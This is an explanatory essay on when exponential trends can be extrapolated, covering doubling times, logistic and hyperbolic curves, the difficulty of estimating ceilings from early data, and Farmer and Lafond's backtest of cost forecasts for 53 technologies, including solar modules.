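# When exponential trends can be extrapolated and when they mislead

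## Exponential growth, doubling times and the curves that resemble them

Many forecasts in technology, demography and public health are based on a quantity that has doubled at regular intervals. Forecasters usually extrapolate by fitting a curve to past data and extending it into the future. Suppose a quantity has doubled five times, once every seven months, and is now 32 times its starting value. What can a forecaster say about the next five doublings?

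If the pace holds, the next five doublings will take another 35 months and bring the quantity to 1,024 times its starting value. But growth of this kind often slows as it nears a limit, and then the sixth or seventh doubling may never happen. Occasionally growth speeds up instead, and the next five doublings take much less time than the last five did. Each outcome corresponds to a type of curve, and the type depends on what is driving the growth.

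### Growth rates and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage in each equal period. Its rate of increase y' is proportional to its current size y, or y' = ky. Its value at time t is y = y₀e^(kt), where y₀ is the starting value and k the continuous growth rate. OpenStax's *Exponential Growth and Decay*, part of a free calculus textbook, gives the example of a colony of 200 bacteria with k = 0.02 per minute. After two hours the colony numbers 2,205. After five hours it numbers about 80,700, and it passes 100,000 less than eleven minutes later. The colony adds more bacteria each minute, even though its percentage growth stays the same, because there are more bacteria to divide.

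The doubling time is how long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. It is the same at every size, so growing from 100 to 200 takes as long as growing from 10,000 to 20,000. It equals (ln 2)/k, or roughly 0.693/k, which is about 35 minutes for the bacteria. A quantity with a doubling time of T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) in a year, so one that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3.

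A growth rate given as a percentage can mean either the yearly increase or the continuous rate k. A quantity that grows by a factor of 3.3 in a year increases by about 230%, but its continuous rate is 1.19 per year, or 119%. A reader who took 119% for the yearly increase would expect the quantity to grow only 2.2-fold. At slow rates the difference is small. At 2% interest, $1,000 becomes $1,020 after a year if interest is paid once at the end, and $1,020.20 if it is compounded daily.

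| Doubling time | Continuous growth rate k, per year | Growth in one year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.77 | 16-fold | 10 months |
| 4 months | 2.08 | 8-fold | 13 months |
| 7 months | 1.19 | 3.3-fold | 23 months |
| 1 year | 0.69 | 2-fold | 3.3 years |
| 2 years | 0.35 | 1.4-fold | 6.6 years |
| 35 years | 0.02 | 1.02-fold | 116 years |

The same formulas apply to a quantity that falls by a constant percentage each period, such as a cost that halves at regular intervals. The halving time is again ln 2 divided by the rate.

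Small errors in a doubling time become large errors in a long forecast. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 380-fold in five years. If the true doubling time is six months, it grows 1,024-fold, and if it is eight months, 181-fold. An uncertainty of one month either way, which would be unremarkable in a short series of noisy data, therefore produces forecasts that differ by a factor of more than five, even if the growth stays exponential.

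### What a logarithmic scale shows and hides

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples, not equal amounts as on an ordinary (linear) scale, so the distance from 10 to 100 is the same as from 100 to 1,000. Taking the logarithm of the exponential formula gives ln y = ln y₀ + kt, the equation of a straight line with slope k. Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

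This is useful because people tend to underestimate exponential growth when they judge it by eye and to read it as linear, an error that psychologists call exponential growth bias. *Is my visualization better than yours?* gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people who tried to predict case numbers expected them to rise by a constant amount in each period. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* describes an experiment in which a logarithmic scale helped participants anticipate the growth, at least at growth rates of around 31%, because they only had to continue a straight line.

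Extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart is easy, but it is risky because the chart hides how much more each doubling adds. In the example of the ten doublings, the first five raise the quantity from 1 to 32, adding 31 units, and the next five raise it from 32 to 1,024, adding 992. Both stretches have the same height on the chart, but the second may require about thirty times as much of whatever the growth consumes, such as money, electricity or susceptible people. The scale also makes errors look small. On a chart that spans ten doublings, an outcome at half the forecast value is only a tenth of the chart's height below the line.

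A logarithmic scale makes it easier to see when growth has stopped being exponential. In an OpenStax exercise, the population of San Francisco is 21,000 in 1850, 56,800 in 1860, 149,500 in 1870 and 234,000 in 1880. It multiplied by 2.7 in the first decade, by 2.6 in the second and by only 1.6 in the third. On a logarithmic scale, the points rise in nearly a straight line until 1870 and then bend. The textbook's best-fitting exponential has a doubling time of about 11 years, but the population was doubling every seven years until 1870 and then grew at a rate that would double it in about fifteen.

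### The logistic curve: growth towards a ceiling

The logistic curve is the commonest of the S-shaped curves. It is almost exponential at first and then slows towards a ceiling, a level that it approaches and does not pass. Pierre Verhulst, a Belgian mathematician, published its equation in 1838:

y' = k(1 − y/L)y

Here L is the ceiling, which ecologists call the carrying capacity when the quantity is a population. The equation is the exponential one with an extra factor in brackets. While y is small compared with L, the factor is close to 1 and y grows almost exponentially at rate k. As y rises, the factor falls, and so does the percentage growth rate. The rate is 90% of k when y is a tenth of the ceiling, 50% of k at half the ceiling, and almost zero near the ceiling.

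The amount added per period, by contrast, increases until the quantity reaches L/2 and then decreases. The point where an S-shaped curve stops accelerating and begins to slow is called its inflection point. Other S-shaped curves have theirs elsewhere. The Gompertz curve, which cancer researchers use to model tumour growth, has its inflection point at about 37% of the ceiling.

A logistic curve looks most like an exponential early on, when a forecaster would most like to know the ceiling. Doubling from 1% to 2% of the ceiling takes about 1.5% longer than it would under pure exponential growth, a delay that ordinary noise in the data would hide. Doubling from 10% to 20% takes 17% longer, and doubling from 25% to 50% takes 58% longer. Once the quantity reaches the inflection point, at half the ceiling, it never doubles again.

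How much this matters depends on how close the quantity is to its limit when the forecast begins. An OpenStax textbook uses the example of white-tailed deer in Kentucky. It cites an observer who said that a deer population with plenty of food and no hunters or other predators doubles every three years, so an exponential model predicts that the state's herd would double in that time. But the herd was already close to the number that the land could sustain, and a model that includes this limit predicts a population far short of twice its initial size after three years. The three-year doubling time was reasonable for deer in general, but it no longer applied to this herd when the forecast began.

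### Hyperbolic growth: infinity at a finite date

Growth can also be faster than exponential, which means that the doubling time keeps shrinking. Hyperbolic growth is the kind that reaches infinity at a finite date. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, write it as

y' = ry^(1+δ)

where r is a positive constant. If δ is zero, this is ordinary exponential growth. If δ is positive, the percentage growth rises as the quantity rises, and any positive value, however small, is enough to produce a date at which the solution becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. In the simplest case, δ = 1, the solution is y = C/(t_c − t), where C is a constant and t_c is the date of the singularity.

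A quantity can mathematically reach infinity at a finite date if its doubling time shrinks by a fixed factor with every doubling, as *Finite-Time Singularity Signature of Hyperinflation* explains. When δ = 1, the factor is two. If the first doubling takes sixteen years, the next ones take eight, four, two and one, so five doublings take 31 years. The infinitely many remaining doublings fit into the thirty-second year. On a logarithmic scale, such growth bends upwards, while exponential growth is a straight line and logistic growth bends down.

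No real quantity becomes infinite, so a hyperbolic curve cannot hold all the way to its singularity. One obstacle is that real processes have a shortest step. Once the doubling time has shrunk to about the length of that step, it cannot shrink further, and growth is still extremely fast but no longer reaches infinity at a fixed date. Johansen and Sornette treat singularities as mathematical idealisations, and read the date of a singularity as a sign that the process will change its character around that time. On this reading, a hyperbolic fit predicts that the trend will break, but not what will follow.

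### What keeps exponential growth going

The equation y' = ky describes a quantity that produces its own increase. Bacteria divide into more bacteria, interest earns further interest, and infected people infect others. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, call this replicative growth and contrast it with direct production, in which existing units do not help make new ones. Their example of direct production is today's humanoid robots, which people build in factories. A factory that makes 1,000 robots a month does so however many already exist, so the stock grows in a straight line. If robots did a substantial part of this work, growth would become replicative.

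Their equation for replicative growth also shows how the three curves are related. Its basic form is y' = ry·e^(βy), where β measures feedback, the effect of the quantity's size on its own growth rate. When β is zero, growth is exponential. When β is weakly negative, the equation is approximately logistic, with a ceiling at −1/β. When β is positive, growth accelerates towards a singularity. *Bubble, Critical Zone and the Crash of Royal Ahold*, a study of a retail company's stock price, illustrates negative and positive feedback with rabbits and people. More rabbits in a valley means less grass for each rabbit, so growth slows. More people means more inventions and more newly settled land, so the food supply can expand along with the population, and growth can speed up. Growth is exactly exponential only if the effects of size are absent or cancel out, so it is a more special case than its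 simple formula suggests.

Another common source of exponential growth is exponential growth in a quantity's inputs, even when the quantity does nothing to increase itself. If performance is proportional to the square root of the money spent on it, and spending doubles every year, performance doubles every two years. The chart looks the same as it would for a self-reproducing population, but the growth depends on the budget. Suppose spending starts at 1% of a country's annual output and the economy barely grows. Within seven years, spending would exceed the country's entire output. A forecaster who knows this can put a limit on the trend even when the performance data show no sign of slowing.

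A long exponential trend may also consist of several shorter S-curves, one taking over as another flattens. *Forecasting* (Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues, 2020), a large review of forecasting methods, notes that a big S-curve can break down into a cascade of smaller ones. In technology, a trend can continue after the method that began it levels off, provided that a successor arrives in time. Extrapolating the trend therefore assumes that one will.

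### What brings it to an end

The most obvious reason growth stops being exponential is that a resource runs out. Exponential growth requires every new unit to have the same conditions as earlier ones, but food, space, materials or money eventually run short.

Saturation is another kind of shortage, in which the supply of new cases runs out. Petropoulos and colleagues describe models that treat the spread of an innovation like the spread of a disease, with adopters passing a product on to people who have not yet adopted it. The best known, the Bass model of 1969, assumes a fixed number of potential buyers, some of whom buy on their own initiative while others imitate earlier buyers. At first, nearly everyone a buyer meets is a potential imitator. Later, most of the people a buyer meets already own the product, so sales fall even though people like it as much as before.

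Growth can also end because behaviour changes, sometimes in response to the growth itself, as when people avoid contact during an epidemic. This is harder to anticipate than a shortage because the earlier data don't show the new behaviour. *The modellers' encounter with ecological theory* (Deveau, Karsten and Teismann, 2018) examines counts of mites on apple trees, which had plenty of food early in the season. An exponential fitted to the first 30 days gives a doubling time of six days, but this rises to ten days when the fit covers 50 days and to 21 when it covers 70. Growth had slowed and stopped between the twentieth and fiftieth days, and the population crashed later in the season, as the mites switched to laying eggs that would not hatch until the following season. A forecaster who extended the six-day doubling time from day 30 to day 70 would have predicted a further hundredfold increase.

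## Why the same data can support very different forecasts

The doubling time fitted to the mite counts depended on how much of the season the fit covered. The period is one of several choices a forecaster makes before extending a curve. Four of these choices can change the forecast greatly: the functional form (the type of curve, such as exponential or logistic), the date at which the data start, the unit of measurement, and the threshold said to matter. Two forecasters who choose differently can reach very different forecasts, even if both act in good faith and their data and arithmetic are correct.

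### Three curves through five values

Suppose a quantity measures 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in years 0 to 4. An exponential with a doubling time of one year matches these values exactly. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 80 comes close, as does a curve whose first doubling takes 1.08 years and whose every later doubling takes 5% less time than the one before. In the table, all three curves start at 1 and pass through 16 in year 4.

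| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | – | – |
| Exponential | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 1,024 |
| Logistic, ceiling 80 | 1 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 8.5 | 16 | 42 | 77 |
| Doubling time shrinking by 5% per doubling | 1 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 7.6 | 16 | 82 | about 4,500 |

Both alternatives stay within 7% of the data. If the measurements are uncertain by 10%, they give no good reason to prefer one curve to another, yet the forecasts for year 10 differ by a factor of almost 60. The third curve reaches infinity during the twenty-second year.

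Choosing the logistic form would still leave the forecast uncertain, because the ceiling of 80 is also a guess. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 stays within 1% of all five values and gives 516 for year 10. Two more years of data would help considerably, since the three curves in the table differ clearly by year 6, but a forecaster in year 4 doesn't have those data.

### The threshold, the start date and the unit

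Many forecasts give the date at which a quantity will cross some important level. In the example, the choice of curve matters little if that level is 50. The accelerating curve crosses it after 5.4 years, the exponential after 5.6 and the logistic curve after 6.5. The choice matters much more if the level is 100, because the first two curves cross it after 6.2 and 6.6 years and the logistic curve never does.

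Forecasters who agree on the same exponential can still predict different dates if they choose different thresholds. Raising the threshold tenfold delays the crossing by about 3.3 doubling times. The choice of threshold therefore needs a justification that does not come from the chart. A region's hospital capacity is a good threshold for an epidemic because some patients go untreated once it is exceeded, whatever the curve looks like. A threshold labelled "transformative" needs an argument that the transformation happens at that level and not at one a hundred times higher.

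When the pace of growth has changed, the forecast depends on where the data starts. If a quantity doubles every two years for eight years and then every year for four, it doubles eight times in twelve years, or once every 18 months on average. Extending that average for another six years gives a 16-fold increase, while extending the recent pace gives a 64-fold one. The full record contains more data, which usually makes an estimate steadier, but it may reflect conditions that no longer exist. The faster recent growth may equally be temporary. Choosing between the two forecasts requires finding out why growth sped up and whether that cause will last.

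A less obvious reason forecasts differ is the choice of unit, because the same progress can be linear in one unit and exponential in another. Chess skill, for example, can be measured in rating points or in odds against a given opponent. In the Elo rating system, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one, counting a draw as half a win. If a player gains 120 points a year, her rating rises in a straight line, while her odds against an opponent of constant strength about double each year.

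A forecaster can make any steadily rising quantity appear to grow linearly or exponentially by changing its scale. Suppose a test score goes from 30 to 50, 60 and 65 in successive years, with each gain smaller than the last. If a forecaster defines a scale of "skill units" on which these scores count as 1, 2, 4 and 8, skill doubles every year. If another labels them 1, 2, 3 and 4, skill grows linearly. In general, labeling each level of a rising quantity with the date it was reached makes growth linear by construction, and raising 2 to the power of that number makes it exponential. Both scales preserve the order of the scores.

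Extrapolations on such a scale have no definite meaning, however. The forecast for the following year is 16 skill units, but the scale is defined only up to 8, so nothing determines which test score corresponds to 16. Chess odds avoid this problem because rating points can be converted to odds at every level. Counts of people, sums of money and amounts of energy are safer still because two equal amounts add up to twice as much, so a doubling has a definite meaning and usually takes a definite amount of resources. With scores, ratings and indices, a forecaster should check whether the trend is still exponential in another reasonable unit.

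### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

More measurements might seem to solve the problem of functional form. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why they often do not, at least while growth is young. (A sigmoid is any S-shaped curve, including the logistic.) They write the growth of such a curve as

y' = k · H(y) · y

In the growth equation dy/dt = ky·H(y), ky is the growth term and H(y) is the damping term, which falls from 1 to 0 as y approaches the ceiling L. For the logistic curve, H(y) is the factor 1 − y/L in Verhulst's equation. Early on, H is close to 1 whatever the ceiling, so early data contain a lot of information about k but very little about H. The inflection point and the ceiling both depend on how H behaves later.

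Perfect measurements would still distinguish a logistic curve from an exponential one. A logistic curve has three unknowns (the growth rate, the ceiling and the starting value), and three exact values are enough to calculate them. But the result is extremely sensitive to small errors in those values. The logistic curve in the table passes through 1, 2.08 and 4.26 in years 0, 1 and 2, and these values, taken to enough decimal places, give the correct ceiling of 80. Rounding them to 1, 2.1 and 4.3 changes each by at most about 1% but lowers the calculated ceiling to 48. If the middle value is instead 1% too low, percentage growth appears to be rising and the calculation yields no ceiling at all.

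The calculation also assumes that the curve is logistic. To show how much depends on this, Sandberg and colleagues use another family of S-curves, with the damping term

H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L)

H is the smaller of 1 and 2 − 2y/L. Below half the ceiling, 2 − 2y/L is greater than 1, so H is exactly 1 and growth is purely exponential. Half the ceiling is also the inflection point, and from there H falls linearly, to 0.5 at three quarters of the ceiling and to 0 at the ceiling itself. Two such curves with different ceilings can therefore be identical until the one with the lower ceiling reaches half of it, and even infinitely many noise-free measurements from before then cannot distinguish them.

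Every curve in this family with a ceiling of 32 or more fits the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 exactly. If the ceiling is 32, growth begins to slow in year 4, right after the last measurement, and the quantity reaches only about 32 by year 10. If the ceiling is 5,000, the quantity reaches 1,024 in year 10 and is still growing exponentially.

Damping that switches on suddenly is a rough model of processes in which growth and its limit have different causes. Armstrong, one of the four authors, gives the example of new technology in an earlier essay, *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*. The first buyers are enthusiasts, while the ceiling depends on the cautious majority who come later. If the two groups behave differently, sales to enthusiasts can't be used to predict how many of the majority will buy. Sandberg and colleagues obtained a similar result by simulating two epidemics, each in a population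 split into groups of 10% and 90%. The groups' immunity levels and incubation periods differed between the two simulations. Case numbers were nearly the same for 18 days and then diverged widely.

### Which quantities the data can pin down

Statisticians call a quantity in a model identifiable if data can determine its value. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (Sharp, Browning and colleagues, 2022) defines a quantity as structurally identifiable if an infinite amount of perfect data would give it a unique value. Practical identifiability depends on the data a researcher has, including their gaps and noise, and on what is already known about the quantity. The ceiling of a logistic curve is structurally identifiable, since three exact values determine it, but it is not practically identifiable early in the process. More observations, less noise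 or outside knowledge can make a quantity practically identifiable, but a lack of structural identifiability usually requires a different model.

Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, measured how late the ceiling becomes practically identifiable. They used three growth models for the cumulative number of cases C in an epidemic, each containing the previous one as a special case:

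- exponential growth, C' = rC
- generalised growth, C' = rC^p, where a value of p below 1 makes growth slower than exponential
- generalised logistic growth, C' = rC^p(1 − C/K), where K is the final size of the epidemic

For the third model, they generated artificial epidemics with a final size of 20,000, added random noise, and fitted the model to the first 20, 30 and so on up to 90 time steps. They did this 500 times for each setting.

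After 20 steps, an artificial epidemic had produced about 120 cases, less than 1% of its final size. With the least noise, the researchers' 95% confidence interval for the final size ran from about 12,800 to 992,000. The upper end would probably have been higher if they had not capped the fitting program's search at 1,000,000. With more noise, the interval ran from about 73,000 to 958,000 and did not contain the true value. In the low-noise case, the interval for the growth rate r ran from 0.14 to 0.35 (the true value was 0.16), which is wide but much more useful than the interval for the final size.

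As the data grew, r and p became tightly constrained before the epidemic peaked, but the upper end of the interval for K remained more than ten times the lower end until about step 50 or 60, around the peak in new cases. By step 90, every version recovered the 20,000 almost exactly, but the forecast was no longer needed. Conditions were also favourable, because the fitted model was the one that had generated the data. When Karami and colleagues applied the model to the 1918 influenza epidemic in San Francisco, they confined the final size to between 28,310 and 30,000. They took that range from the cumulative total for the whole epidemic, which a forecaster in the middle of the outbreak would not have had.

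### What happens when forecasters fit an S-curve anyway

Software that fits a logistic curve will estimate a ceiling even when the data contain no evidence of one. In another simulation, Sandberg and colleagues modeled a contagion spreading among individual people and repeatedly fitted a logistic curve to the cumulative cases as the outbreak progressed. Until the true inflection point, at around time 20, the estimated inflection point stayed close to the date of the forecast, so anyone following the forecasts would have expected at every update that the outbreak was about to turn.

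The estimated ceiling also tends to be wrong, settling at around twice the current level. For a logistic curve, this is the same mistake as placing the inflection point at today's date, because the curve's final level is twice its level at the inflection point. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, provided that damping builds up gradually or late. If damping is strong at first and then eases, the estimate may instead be too high.

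Market researchers ran into the same problem decades earlier with the Bass model of how products spread. In *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) refitted the model to data on twelve innovations as they added later observations. On average, when the observed number of adopters rose by 10%, the estimated size of the whole market, which is the curve's ceiling, rose by about 5%. They found much the same in simulations where the Bass model was exactly right, and the estimates were as much as 20% too low in realistic conditions, so a wrong choice of curve cannot be the whole explanation. They also tried more flexible models, with more parameters, on six innovations, and those estimates drifted more.

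Forecasts of "peak oil" had a similar history. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that oil production would peak around 1970 in the United States and between 1985 and 2000 worldwide. Sandberg and colleagues recount that forecasters have since announced an imminent global peak many times, some by fitting S-curves to cumulative production, while production continued to rise. The data were plentiful, and the assumption of a finite supply was reasonable. Sandberg and colleagues also describe S-curve forecasts of COVID-19 that predicted its end too soon.

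Knowing part of the mechanism should improve a forecast, but a test by Sandberg and colleagues gives only limited evidence that it does. They took five noisy measurements from before the inflection point of a logistic curve whose ceiling and growth rate were both 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated the procedure 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when the program was given the correct rate. However, they varied more when the rate was known (a standard deviation of 0.19, against 0.14). The program also assumed beforehand that the ceiling was equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2. Because the midpoint of that range is 1, a forecast made without any data would have been correct on average.

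### Why the best fit is a poor guide

Meade and Islam (1998), in *Technological Forecasting*, concluded that "measures of fit alone give inadequate guidance for model identification". They examined the strategy of trying many curves and keeping the one that fits best, using 29 models from the forecasting literature sorted into three classes according to when the inflection point occurs. They then simulated data from known processes to see whether a forecaster would pick the right model, and found it easier to identify a class of plausible models than the best one.

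Fit measures only how well a curve describes the period with data. In the five-value example, all the candidates nearly agree over that period, so their fit can't be used to determine which will be right later. A flexible curve may also fit better only because it follows the noise, which it then projects into the future. *Forecasting the Diffusion of Innovations*, a 2001 review by Meade and Islam, concludes that simpler models of how innovations spread tend to forecast better than complex ones, and that no single model is best for every process.

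Meade and Islam therefore added a test of stability, which measures how well a model forecasts one step ahead as the data arrive. They used fit and stability together to select a group of models and combined the forecasts, and the combinations tended to outperform the individual models. This is better than trusting the best fit, but it cannot supply information that is missing from the data. Meade's later presentation, *Applications of Diffusion Models in Telecommunications*, still lists high uncertainty before the inflection point among the weaknesses of these models. The combined forecast also depends on the method of averaging. In the example, the average of the three forecasts for year 10 is about 1,900, or about 700 on a logarithmic scale, and neither average shows how much the forecasts differ.

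### When will the exponential bend?

A good exponential fit is weak evidence that exponential growth will continue, since an S-curve would fit the same data almost as well. Exponential growth in a physical quantity does eventually level off, as people who doubt these forecasts often point out, but that doesn't tell us when, and the data can't rule out either an early ceiling or a distant one. A forecast that growth will level off at 80 therefore needs its own evidence, just as a forecast that it will reach 1,024 does.

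In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) collects cases in which forecasters predicted too early that a trend would slow. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would level off in countries where they kept falling, and a series of energy forecasts showed the growth of solar power levelling off year after year, but it continued. He also criticises a rival curve that researchers fitted to data on AI capabilities. Because these examples were chosen, they don't establish how often people predict a slowdown too early, but they do show that a sceptical forecast can be wrong repeatedly and in the same direction.

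Alexander proposes that someone who knows nothing about the process default to Lindy's law and expect a trend to last about as long again as it already has. In the version he uses, a seven-year-old trend has a 22% chance of ending within two years. This estimate still depends on the choice of start date. If the same trend began nine years ago, the chance falls to 18%. The rule also gives the same answer for two trends of the same age, even if one is about to exhaust its resources and the other has barely used them.

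Evidence about the limit is more useful than either rule or fit, as Alexander also says. The record speed of aircraft rose through several generations of engine, and he argues that a good engineer could have worked out that the last, the ramjet, would reach its limit at about 3,500 km/h. Predicting that the record would stand also required judging that no country would pay to develop a successor. In the invented example, the values might be the number of households in a village that own a certain machine. If the village has 80 households, the forecaster can rule out forecasts of 1,024 and 4,500 without fitting a curve. The timing remains uncertain, because some households may be keener to buy than others.

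## Testing extrapolation on the costs of 53 technologies

For most technologies, nobody knows in advance where the limit lies. Forecasters can still measure how far off simple extrapolation has been by running a backtest, in which they forecast using only data from before a past date and compare the forecast with what followed. Farmer and Lafond (2015) did this for the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to beer, in *How predictable is technological progress?* Their results are some of the best evidence that extrapolation can work, and also show how wide the range around a careful extrapolation has to be.

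They assumed that each technology's cost changes by a roughly constant percentage a year, which they call a generalised Moore's law, after the trend in computer chips. They did not try to explain why any particular cost fell, so the backtest measures how well past costs alone predict later ones.

### The records and the forecasts

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 yearly records of costs or prices, most of them from a database at the Santa Fe Institute. The records cover chemicals, energy, computer hardware, household appliances, food and DNA sequencing. They kept the 53 technologies whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Of these, 39 are chemicals and metals. Many of the chemical records stop around 1970 because they come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book.

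For each forecast, they took six consecutive years of costs, which give five yearly changes, and extended the average change up to 20 years ahead. They then moved the six-year window forward by a year and repeated this until the record ran out, which produced 6,391 forecasts in all. Six years is a very short history for a 20-year forecast, but a longer window would have left many of the shorter records with few forecasts or none.

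The test is smaller than the number of forecasts suggests, because forecasts from neighbouring years share most of their data. Long records also produce far more forecasts than short ones. The price of milk in the United States, with 79 years of data, accounts for 1,270 forecasts, or about a fifth of the total. Only nine of the 53 records are long enough for a forecast 20 years ahead. Farmer and Lafond found that the results were much the same when they gave every technology equal weight.

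### Why the shocks accumulate

The usual way to extrapolate a cost is to fit a straight line to its logarithm:

y_t = y₀ + μt + e_t

Here y_t is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the slope and e_t is that year's deviation from the line. Each deviation lasts a single year, so if a shortage makes a product 20% more expensive than the line predicts, the forecast for the following year is back on the line.

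Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift instead:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Each year's cost now starts from the previous year's cost and changes by an average amount μ (the drift) plus a random shock n_t. After the same shortage, next year's forecast starts from the higher cost, and the cost stays 20% above its old path until later shocks happen to push it back. Because shocks accumulate in this model, a cost can move far from any line drawn through its early values.

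Under the trend-line model, a forecaster who knew the line exactly could predict costs 20 years ahead as accurately as next year's costs. With a random walk, the uncertainty grows every year even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

The model's estimated drift is the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost, which equals the last logarithm minus the first, divided by the number of changes. The values in between affect only the estimate of the volatility K, the standard deviation of the yearly changes, which measures how much the pace varies from year to year.

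### How the error grows

A forecast made this way can be wrong because future shocks are unpredictable and because the forecaster estimated the drift from a limited number of past changes. Farmer and Lafond's formula adds up the two errors.

Suppose the forecaster has observed m yearly changes and forecasts τ years ahead. Each future year adds one shock with variance K². Independent variances add up, so the shocks contribute τK². The estimated drift is an average of m changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecaster applies the same drift in every future year, which multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ². The total variance is K²A, where

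A = τ + τ²/m

The two terms are equal when τ = m, that is, when the forecast covers as many years as the data. For shorter forecasts, future shocks cause most of the error, and the typical error grows roughly with the square root of the number of years ahead. For longer ones, error in the estimated drift dominates, and the typical error grows almost in proportion to the number of years ahead. In a 20-year forecast from five yearly changes, error in the estimated drift accounts for 80% of the variance.

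The same formula works for a quantity that grows. For example, a quantity might have doubled every year on average over six yearly changes, with a volatility of 0.3. In about two thirds of years, it would grow between 1.5-fold and 2.7-fold. The central forecast for five years ahead is a 32-fold rise (2⁵). A is 5 + 25/6, or 9.17, and the standard deviation of the error is 0.3 × √9.17, or 0.91.

The volatility is also estimated from six changes, so the errors follow Student's t-distribution with m − 1 = 5 degrees of freedom, which has wider tails than the normal distribution. A 95% prediction interval therefore extends 2.57 standard deviations either side of the forecast, instead of the 1.96 for a normal distribution. This is 2.33 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 10, so the interval runs from about 3-fold to about 330-fold.

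| Years ahead | Central forecast | 95% prediction interval | Share of variance due to the estimated drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 0.9 to 4.6 | 14% |
| 2 | 4-fold | 1.1 to 14 | 25% |
| 5 | 32-fold | 3 to 330 | 45% |
| 10 | 1,024-fold | 19 to 55,000 | 63% |

More history would narrow the interval less than one might expect. With 24 yearly changes and the same volatility, the five-year interval would still run from 7-fold to about 150-fold, because most of that range comes from future shocks, which past data cannot remove.

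These intervals assume that each year's shock is independent of the last. In the cost data, unusually good or bad years tended to follow years of the same kind. This pattern, called positive autocorrelation, widens the interval because successive shocks cancel out less often. At the strength of autocorrelation Farmer and Lafond chose for their data, the five-year interval in the example becomes roughly 1.6-fold to 640-fold. Their formula for autocorrelated shocks is only approximate when the record is so short.

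### What the backtest found

The squared errors grew with the length of the forecast, τ, much as τ + τ²/m predicts, from one year to 20. But they were about twice as large as the model with independent shocks implied. Farmer and Lafond therefore added autocorrelation and set its strength, θ, to 0.63, which made the predicted errors match the observed ones.

Farmer and Lafond chose θ to fit these errors, so the match in overall size is not an independent success. Their estimates of θ from the individual cost records averaged 0.25, which predicted errors that were too small. It is more impressive that a single value of θ fitted the errors at all 20 forecast lengths, and that the pooled errors followed the predicted t-distribution. The records were too short to show whether autocorrelation differs between technologies, as they think it probably does.

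They also varied the length of the window. Errors shrank as they used more past data, up to 16 yearly changes, the most they could test on a reasonable number of technologies. For these technologies, the long record was usually a better guide than the recent pace, though a few did break from their trends.

Faster-improving technologies were less predictable. Volatility averaged about 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. The cost of photovoltaic modules, the panels that turn sunlight into electricity, fell at a continuous rate of 10% a year with a volatility of 0.15. For DNA sequencing, the rate was 84% and the volatility 0.83. A technology that improved twofold each year would typically have a volatility of about 0.55, well above the 0.3 in the example, and its five-year interval would run from a fall of more than half to a rise of more than 2,000-fold. Rapid progress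 therefore does not make a trend safer to extend, even when the improvement looks much larger than the noise on a chart.

Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias toward optimism or pessimism in forecasts of up to 11 years. Over longer periods, progress was usually somewhat slower than forecast. That would be expected if some technologies were approaching a limit, but the evidence is thin because only 20 of the records are long enough for a 12-year forecast. A forecaster who extends a cost trend by 15 or 20 years should probably expect the actual cost to be a little above the central forecast.

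### The technologies left out

The most important limitation is how Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies. They left out 13 records because the costs in them showed no significant improvement, including those for crude oil, petrol, corn, cane sugar and nuclear electricity. This made sense for a study of improving technologies, but they chose using the complete records, and a forecaster would have had only the data up to the time of the forecast.

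Nuclear power became commercial in the 1950s, at about the same time as solar cells found their first practical use, and people had reason to hope that both would become cheaper. By 2013, a watt of solar capacity cost about 2,330 times less than in 1956, adjusted for inflation, while the cost of nuclear electricity had risen two- or threefold. For several decades, experts' forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

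Leaving out these records does not necessarily make the error formula wrong. The drift doesn't appear in A, so the formula might work just as well for a technology that gets no cheaper. But the backtest only measures how far costs stray from the forecast for technologies that turn out to improve. It can't be used to estimate how often a new technology with a few years of falling costs will go on improving.

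Breaking a cost into its parts can sometimes help show whether a trend can continue. Fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of coal-fired electricity, and the price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years without a long-term trend. Unless power stations become much more efficient, cheaper construction can't push the total below the cost of the fuel. Solar panels use no fuel, so their falling cost had no similar floor.

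### Scoring the forecast for solar panels

Farmer and Lafond also forecast the future price of solar modules. Using 33 yearly price changes up to 2013, when modules cost $0.82 per watt of capacity, they predicted that the price would keep falling by about 10% a year. They estimated about a 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013.

Their published parameters give a central forecast of $0.27 for 2024, with a 95% prediction interval from about $0.06 to $1.24. For 2025, the central forecast is $0.25 and the interval runs from $0.05 to $1.23. All amounts are in 2013 dollars.

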